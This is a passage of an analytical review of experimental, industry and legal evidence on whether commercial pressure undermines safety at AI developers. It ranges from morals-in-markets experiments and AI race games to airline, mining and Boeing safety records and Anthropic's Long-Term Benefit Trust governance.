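Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that almost the same share of mice died in both conditions, 46% when people decided alone and 48% when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech replied that if traders had kept their private standards, both would have accepted €10 in only 21% of pairs, far below the observed 48%. Breyer and Weimann answered that a trader who wants very little can strike a deal with one who wants more than €10. They are right, but their own comparison is still inconclusive. If people kept their private standards and met at random, a deal would be possible in at least 21% of pairs (both accept €10) and at most 71% (at least one does). The observed 48% falls within this range, so it is compatible with bargaining having a large effect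 on people's standards or none.

They also argued that choosing alone at a fixed price is more like ordinary shopping than bargaining is. That may be true, but a company negotiating a large contract is more like the bargainers. Their more damaging objection was that the two groups differed in several ways at once. The bargainers negotiated the price, shared the decision with another person, and played ten rounds of which only one counted, while the people deciding alone chose once.

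Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether the number of rounds explained the result. In Zurich, they gave 404 people the choice of taking up to 20 Swiss francs, or leaving the money and having the researchers pay 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some decided alone and others bargained, and within each group some decided once and others ten times. The table gives the share who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

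| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech in effect did, gives the same large difference they found. When the number of rounds is equal, the market makes almost no difference. But the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. For ten rounds, a rough 95% interval for the market's effect runs from 7 percentage points fewer people taking the money to 17 points more. Bartling and colleagues claimed only that neither experiment shows markets eroding moral values, not that markets never do so.

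Repetition mattered partly because the researchers counted anyone who gave in even once in ten rounds as willing. If we use each person's median price instead, 57% were willing in each ten-round condition, still more than among people who chose once. About 40% of those who decided alone for ten rounds never changed their price, and this group was no more willing than people who decided once. Among the rest, 89% would take 10 francs or less in their least moral round, but 42% would in their most moral one.

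This probably matters more for AI companies than the dispute about markets, because a developer that releases a new model every few months repeatedly faces the same choice between safety and speed.

### Paying more to spare someone else

In the mouse experiment, participants could avoid doing harm only by refusing to trade. Most real companies can also sell a more expensive product that does less harm. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studied this option in a laboratory market where firms could produce cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and do less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price.

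*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2019. In that study, it made little difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread across many. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the potential victims are often numerous and unknown. Bartling, Valero and Weber also found that buyers chose responsible products more often when their incomes rose.

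These results give limited support to the "race to the top", because buyers can pay a premium for the safer product only if they can tell which one it is, and customers of AI companies usually can't.

### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) used many experimental designs in *Competition and moral behavior* to avoid relying on just one. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly chose 50 of the 95 submissions, and ran the 45 that the teams finished. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these experiments, about 400 to each.

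The designs varied. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each, with no check on their honesty. Those in the competitive condition also got £0.70 if they reported more than a rival. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive condition, the best of 25 players at the slider task won £10.

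On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.144). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave more morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The original difference between 46% and 72% in the mouse experiment is about seven times as large, by a standard conversion.

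Results varied across designs by more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The average may also overstate the effect. The half of the designs that other teams rated best showed no clear effect when analysed separately, and the average shrinks to −0.066 without four designs in which competitors and non-competitors dropped out at different rates.

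In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a participant win, just as cutting safety tests might help an AI company. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that competition had a larger effect in these designs, but there were too few to detect a modest difference. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that competition by itself corrupts people. They are less informative about a race in which the careful competitor loses nearly everything.

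### Experiments framed as races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, comes closer to that situation. They analysed data from 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two players shared the points if they were tied.

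A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for players who chose it less often. In a nine-round race with the 90% risk, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99. Each player is therefore strongly tempted to edge ahead, although both do very badly if they keep doing so.

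Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later.

The rival's previous move did predict an unsafe choice. If a player in an average position had just played Safe and would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after the rival played Safe, the estimated probability after the rival played Unsafe was about 65%. This fits the race to the bottom, but it also means that one player's restraint tended to go with the other's.

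The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play mainly after both players had just played Safe, and even this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, which assumed that position affected everyone in the same way, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

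In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to AI models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%. These figures don't support ranking the companies, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, was at 54%, and prompts that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks moved the models' rates by 51 to 98 percentage points.

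It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven in this comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. For now, such simulations are better for finding flaws in a game's design than for predicting what executives will do.

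### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The tendency to match a rival's last move is probably the finding that best applies to AI companies. Frontier developers watch each other closely and compete with the same few rivals for years, while players in the race experiment faced one stranger for about ten rounds. Companies therefore have more opportunity to reward restraint and punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such rewards and punishments can keep even selfish firms at a safe pace.

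The stakes are much harder to extrapolate. In the mouse experiment, 46% of people deciding alone accepted €10 and about 73% would accept some amount up to €50, so larger sums would probably persuade more people. A possible catastrophe should matter more to people than a mouse's life. However, directors mostly decide about other people's money, and may feel they owe it to shareholders to take a risk they would refuse for themselves.

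Boards also decide as groups. In their reply to Luetge and Rusch, Falk and Szech reported that people in another mouse experiment behaved less morally when responsibility was spread across a group than when they decided alone. This is worrying for boards, because a director can vote for a risky release knowing that it would pass anyway. But companies employ safety researchers and lawyers whose job includes objecting, and these experiments had nobody in that role. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, who may differ from directors in ways that matter. For instance, Deckers, Falk and colleagues found that women and more intelligent people were less willing to harm third parties.

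Reputation should make companies more careful than anonymous participants, at least where outsiders can see what they do. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to decisions that stay inside the company, such as how thoroughly to test a model before using it internally. The experiments also leave out the threat of regulation. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not make players in the race choose more safely, but they were playing an unfamiliar game for a couple of pounds. A company with a legal department would presumably take the risk of a large fine more seriously.

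The biggest gap is that a setback in the race experiments hurts only the player who took the risk, so these experiments test prudence rather than responsibility. The mouse and leprosy experiments involve harm to others but no race. Researchers could combine the two features by cancelling a donation to a patient whenever a winner who played unsafely suffers a setback, and comparing these players with others whose setbacks hurt only themselves. If the threat to the patient made players act more safely when they were level but not when they were behind, that would be direct evidence for hypothesis (b), that people care about safety but competition limits what they do about it. Researchers could also run the game with teams of experienced managers, some of which include a member paid to argue for caution, to test whether a safety team changes the result.

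## What happened in other industries

Players in the race experiments risked only their own prize money. Airlines, mines and factories have faced similar temptations for decades with lives at stake, and government agencies have recorded their accidents. These records are the nearest thing to base rates for how safety changes when a company is short of money or under pressure from shareholders. Most of the victims were employees or customers, who can demand higher wages or take their business elsewhere. Companies have less reason to protect anyone else, so the records may understate how much financial pressure increases harm to outsiders.

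### Companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, allowing for factors such as flight length, experience and the general improvement in aviation. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

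To check whether good managers were simply better at both making money and avoiding crashes, Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. The link between low profits and accidents became stronger. It was clearest for the smaller carriers. In this comparison, a 10-point fall in a small airline's margin predicts about 32% more accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest carriers, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watched them more closely. The biggest AI companies can also raise money easily, but they have no equivalent of the FAA.

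Debt can have a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (again one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. At a site with 1,000 workers, that is about two injuries more than the usual 41. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

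Cohn and Wardlaw did not consider this strong evidence of causation, so they also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the credit crunch of 2007–2008, and swings in the oil price, which gave oil companies more or less to spend on their other businesses. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 affected companies, but it is unlikely that something else explains all three results.

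They also found that companies with more injuries were worth less, by 6.1% for each standard deviation increase in injuries. If the injuries caused the lower value, companies short of cash skimped on prevention even though it was a good investment. This is a problem for hypothesis (a), that safety and profit mostly coincide, because a company that needs money this year may cut safety first even if safety is profitable over ten years.

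*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined the pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, which lasts only weeks. Investors can punish a company heavily for missing a forecast by a cent, so managers who expect to miss narrowly look for savings. In federal records for 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met or barely beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After accounting for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that just met or barely beat the forecasts.

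The group that includes companies that comfortably beat the forecasts had fewer injuries. If busy periods had raised both profits and injuries without anyone cutting corners, those companies should have had the most. Injuries were also higher at companies that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel also found that the gap between the groups was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with large government contracts. Hypothesis (c), that companies act responsibly only where it pays, predicts this pattern.

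Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found something similar at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This fits poorly with Rose's finding, which would lead us to expect airlines far below their goal to be the least safe. The study does suggest that the temptation to economize on safety is greatest when a small saving would be enough to meet the target. An AI company might be in that position if a model is nearly ready and revenue is slightly short near the end of the quarter.

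Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts following them had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak.

### Going public

The recent stock market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic could improve or weaken safety. A listed company has more money for precautions and more journalists watching it, but its shareholders can see profits much more easily than precautions.

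*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) and *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) tracked American coal mines as they passed between private and listed owners. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied listed companies that private equity firms bought and took private. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared listed companies with similar private ones.

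| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gilje and Wittry | 4,257 coal mines, before and after a listed company owned them | 57% more violations of the kind unlikely to cause an accident; 13% more coal per hour |
| Chen and Wittry | Coal mines, before and after a listed company owned them | 33% more safety violations; 11% more coal |
| Cohn and colleagues | 244 listed companies, before and after a buyout | 11% to 15% fewer injuries |
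| Liang and colleagues | Listed and private companies | About 8% fewer injuries at listed companies, before adjustment |

Three of the four results suggest that listed owners are worse for safety. All three come from following the same workplaces through a change of owner, which is usually more convincing than comparing different companies. The buyout result is particularly striking because buyouts normally add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had linked to more injuries.

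Chen and Wittry argue that scattered shareholders can't watch managers closely, so they pay managers for output, and managers then push each mine harder. Violations per ton of coal rose by about 20%, so higher production alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase was largest where ownership became most dispersed and where companies relied more on bonuses. Independent directors, committed large shareholders, unions and strict inspectors all reduced it.

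In the mid-2010s, California and Norway ordered two large public investors to sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. Chen and Wittry found that violations then rose at those companies, but not at producers of coal for steelmaking, which the orders did not cover. When investors avoid a company on ethical grounds, it may therefore lose the shareholders most likely to restrain it.

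Gilje and Wittry found that all of the deterioration occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Managers of listed mines may have cut corners then because shareholders could not tell bad luck from bad management. When the government moved its inspection offices farther from some mines, violations rose at listed ones but not at private ones. The extra output was worth about $3.19 million a year to the average mine.

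Liang and colleagues attribute their opposite result to scrutiny. Journalists and regulators paid more attention to listed companies, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Liang argued in Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that regulators with limited staff are right to concentrate on companies that are already visible. Evidence from coal mining also supports the scrutiny explanation. Christensen and colleagues, whom Gilje and Wittry cite, found that mines became safer and less productive after a 2010 law made their owners report safety records to investors.

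So listing on a stock exchange probably makes a company more careful about harms that reporters and regulators can see, and less careful about other harms. Investors' pressure on Anthropic should, on this evidence, be weaker than its share sale alone would suggest, because its founders still hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Bonuses linked to revenue or release dates would be a bad sign at any of these companies.

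### Two attempts at self-regulation

Companies that fear regulation, or each other's accidents, sometimes write their own rules. The chemical industry did so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main trade association required its members to adopt. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

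Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could have met the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less office paper. Companies graded themselves. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used official emissions data for 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, but few companies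 joined or left, so this test had little data to use. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. It seems safer to conclude that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care probably didn't cause the decline.

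The programme's record on accidents may be better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and concluded that membership reduced accidents. Companies had more reason to follow the safety codes because an explosion can destroy their own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

Stronger enforcement came later, with mixed results. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. But in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that outside checks and a system for disciplining members seemed to have helped with toxic chemicals.

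Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident also harmed the others, and that this effect shrank after the industry created the programme. The companies therefore seem to have gained some protection from each other's accidents during the same years that King and Lenox found members cleaning up no faster than non-members. Voluntary commitments that AI companies sign together could likewise reassure the public before they change any company's behaviour.

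The standard example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

Unlike the early Responsible Care, INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams spend days watching people work, then grade the plant. INPO shows the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities together, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who understand what the grade means.

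Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further and close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left.

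Each nuclear utility also had good reason to think that another accident anywhere would ruin them all. Federal law makes every operator help pay for a severe accident at someone else's reactor, and its share can exceed $100 million for each reactor it operates. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a coal mine disaster, other mines in the same state produced 11% less for the same inputs and had 18% to 80% fewer accidents. The lost output cost about two and a half times what the added safety was worth by standard estimates.

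INPO's contribution is hard to isolate. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its rules in the same years. The utilities of 1979 were also mostly local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers and could often pass the cost on to those customers.

AI companies have part of this arrangement at best. A catastrophe at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them, so they share some interest in preventing one. But they compete for the same customers, no insurer could cover the worst losses, and no American regulator both inspects their models and has the power to shut them down. Competition may matter less than the gaps in insurance and regulation. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety didn't deteriorate at nuclear plants that moved from regulated utilities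 to companies selling in competitive markets. However, a reactor earns nothing while regulators keep it shut, whereas an AI company can usually keep selling its old model during an investigation of the new one.

### How pressure reached the engineers at Boeing

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced how a sales target can change a technical decision in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Statistics can show that pressure and accidents go together, but not how the pressure affects technical decisions.

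In 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order Airbus's new, more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737, because designing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. It then promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, whose first order was for 150 planes, included a discount of at least $1 million per plane if regulators required that training.

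The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and they agreed to present it to outsiders as part of an older system. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, even though Boeing engineers had by then made the software more powerful. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic.

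The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned in 2018 that exhausted workers were falling behind schedule. He recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing kept it running.

At each step, people at Boeing protected a promise about training or a delivery date and accepted what looked like a small technical risk. Nobody had to choose between profit and the 346 lives lost in the crashes. The decisions were bad for shareholders too, since the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, compared with about $150 million at stake in Southwest's first order. A company can make this kind of mistake even if its leaders sincerely believe that safety is good business.

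The committee chose its documents after two crashes, though, and similar emails probably exist for aircraft that fly safely. The report is good evidence of how commercial pressure can reach engineers, but not of how often this ends in disaster. It suggests looking at what AI companies promise before testing starts. If a sales team has promised a customer a model by a certain date, the people who test it are in roughly the same position as Boeing's engineers.

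### Public benefit corporations outside AI

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which Boeing was not, but there is little evidence of how this legal form has worked in other industries. *The Future or Fancy?* (Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, 2021) studied about 300 public benefit corporations that raised venture capital between 2013 and 2019, and found that ordinary profit-seeking investors were willing to fund them. This may mean that investors don't mind the public purpose, or that they don't expect it to reduce their returns.

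*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (J. Haskell Murray, 2015) found that fewer than ten of 100 benefit corporations had published the annual report on their social performance that state law required. Many of these companies were tiny and may not have known about the requirement, and hardly anyone was enforcing it.

Only a couple of dozen public benefit corporations have been listed on stock exchanges, among them the insurer Lemonade, the education company Coursera and the egg producer Vital Farms. The largest for years was Veeva, which makes software for drug companies and was worth a little over $40 billion when its shareholders approved its conversion in 2021. Anthropic raised about twice that in a single share sale. None of the listed companies has had to decide whether to delay a product that might endanger millions of people.

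The craft marketplace Etsy is a discouraging example. It was privately certified as a socially responsible company, and keeping the certification would have required it to become a public benefit corporation. Etsy gave up the certification in 2017, after activist investors pushed for higher profits and the board replaced the chief executive. One case proves little, but more research on companies that abandon a public purpose would be useful, because studies of companies that still have one leave out the failures. Researchers could also compare injuries or pollution at the same companies before and after they become public benefit corporations.

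### Harms that can be counted and harms that can't

The injury studies apply quite well to everyday harms of AI, such as privacy leaks, bad medical advice and fraud committed with a chatbot's help. These harms are frequent enough to count, and customers, courts and journalists can respond to them. If AI companies behave like the employers that Caskey and Ozel studied, financial pressure might increase such harms by roughly 5% to 15%, which would be worth preventing but far from a collapse in standards.

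Catastrophes are different because nobody can wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. Even with nearly a thousand airline accidents in her sample, Rose's main estimate fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. As an invented example, suppose ten AI companies each have a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster every year, unless commercial pressure has doubled it. The chance of ten years without a disaster at any of them would be 90% if the risk hadn't doubled and 82% if it had. After ten such years, an observer who started at even odds would be only 52.5% confident that the risk hadn't doubled. A company's clean record is therefore almost no evidence about its largest risks.

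For those risks, the coal mines and the 737 MAX are better comparisons. When publicly listed companies took over mines, Gilje and Wittry found an increase in violations that would probably never cause an accident, but not in those most likely to cause one. Deaths still rose fourfold against the sample average. An AI company under similar pressure might keep improving the behaviour its customers notice while shortening a test for some unlikely danger, so that its public record would look better each year while its largest risk grew.

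Researchers can still count what comes before an accident. Mine inspectors record violations whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the airlines in Rose's study reported about 87 dangerous incidents and three accidents per million departures in the 1980s. For AI, the equivalents would include shortened tests, safety objections that managers overruled, and monitoring that staff switched off to save time. An outside inspector would have to collect these figures, because a company that reports its own incidents honestly will look worse than one that hides them. If the inspector began before OpenAI's listing and continued afterwards, the figures could show whether public shareholders had the same effect at OpenAI as in the coal mines.

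## Legal structures meant to protect a company's mission

Shareholders of an ordinary corporation can elect, replace and sue its directors. Customers and the public have no such rights, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures that are supposed to let their directors choose safety when it conflicts with profit.

The best test of a legal structure meant to protect a company's mission is whether it has ever stopped a plan that would have made money. It also matters whether outsiders would find out, because a committee that blocks releases without disclosing it looks the same to the public as one that approves everything.

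### What Delaware law requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose named in its charter. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The statute doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement might approve. Owning shares in the company isn't by itself a conflict. If a board believed that a new model could speed up medical research but had a small chance of helping terrorists, a court would probably uphold a decision either to release it tomorrow or to hold it back for six months.

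Courts will usually let directors of an ordinary corporation take a costly precaution if the directors say it protects the company's long-term value. Directors run into legal trouble when they admit to putting something else first. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they openly wanted to protect the site's community culture rather than the value of its shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had a much better defence. They would also have more freedom to refuse a high bid for the company than Twitter's directors had.

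The form therefore protects directors who want to be responsible, but puts little pressure on those who don't. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of the company would cost around $30 billion. Going public therefore let far more people sue. A charity that thinks Anthropic is careless could buy enough shares to do so, but so could a hedge fund that thinks it spends too much on safety. The court would defer to the directors in both cases. Most Delaware charters also protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, so a winning shareholder would usually get an order to change course and no money.

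People the company harms can't sue under this law, because it gives directors no duty to them. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence.

The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Unless the charter requires it, they don't have to publish the report or have anyone check it. They also choose how to measure success, which leaves Anthropic a great deal of leeway, according to experts quoted by ABC News.

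A company can even give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two thirds of shareholders' votes for this, but since 2020 it has by default required only a majority. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

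Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the public benefit corporation form doesn't make directors accountable to the public or change their incentives. It created the trust to try to do both.

### Who controls Anthropic

The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, set out five classes of shares, which separate votes from ownership much more sharply than usual:

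| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
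| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders' special share is weak evidence about their motives, because many founders who care mostly about money want one too. Such shares are far more common than this kind of trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

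*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, explains that after the share sale the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

Anthropic's S-1 explicitly rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Which party could block another depends on which parties are in dispute.

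Anthropic's structure strongly protects restraint that the founders themselves want. If public shareholders wanted a release and the founders wanted to wait, the shareholders would lose, because they can't outvote the founders' share and have no vote on the trust's four directors. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They could sell their shares or sue, but a suit would probably fail.

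If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote, even if they had given away nearly all their stock.

Suppliers have leverage that no charter can remove. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both without voting rights. But Google has also promised another $10 billion of financing if certain conditions are met, and the chipmaker AMD will invest more only as Anthropic receives and installs its chips. Zinner cautions that such contracts don't show that a supplier has ever used them to apply pressure. For now, Anthropic has enough money to resist some pressure. It estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the November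 share sales. Its commitments come to $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September and more than ten times that amount in later years.

Suppose the trustees want to wait and the founders want a release. The trustees can't order Anthropic to wait, but they could try to persuade the four directors they elected. If that failed, they could replace them with directors who would outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The founders can't use their special share to prevent the replacements. But replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release that is a week away, and the new directors would have to use their own judgement rather than take instructions.

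The trust also lacked a board majority for part of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the trustees had not filled the seat by October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties, so he would have prevailed in a dispute that set the trust's directors against the others. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, and leaving it empty for five months suggests that they didn't expect such a dispute soon.

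If the trustees and founders both want a release, nobody else in the structure could stop it, except possibly the employees on the limited matters where they vote, so the trustees' judgement matters. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought this group looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. They may be very good at recognising evasive answers, but they would rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

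Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once the founders' share is gone, directors not elected by the trust will presumably depend on public shareholders, but the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share. It also noted that Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. That committee also hears about new trustees in advance. It has no published right to reject them, but an independent committee would have looked better.

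### How the trust can be overruled

From the start, Anthropic's trust allowed shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that this would require a sufficiently large supermajority, and that the required majority would grow as the trust became more powerful. It did this because the experimental structure might go wrong. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called the provision a kind of failsafe that protects shareholders' interests.

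Critics saw the possibility of a shareholder override as a weakness in the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly demonstrated that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The thresholds for an override were secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would take two large investors or nearly all shareholders. The charter of September 2026 didn't settle this. It allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust consented, so loops inferred that any power to override the trustees had to be in their unpublished trust agreement.

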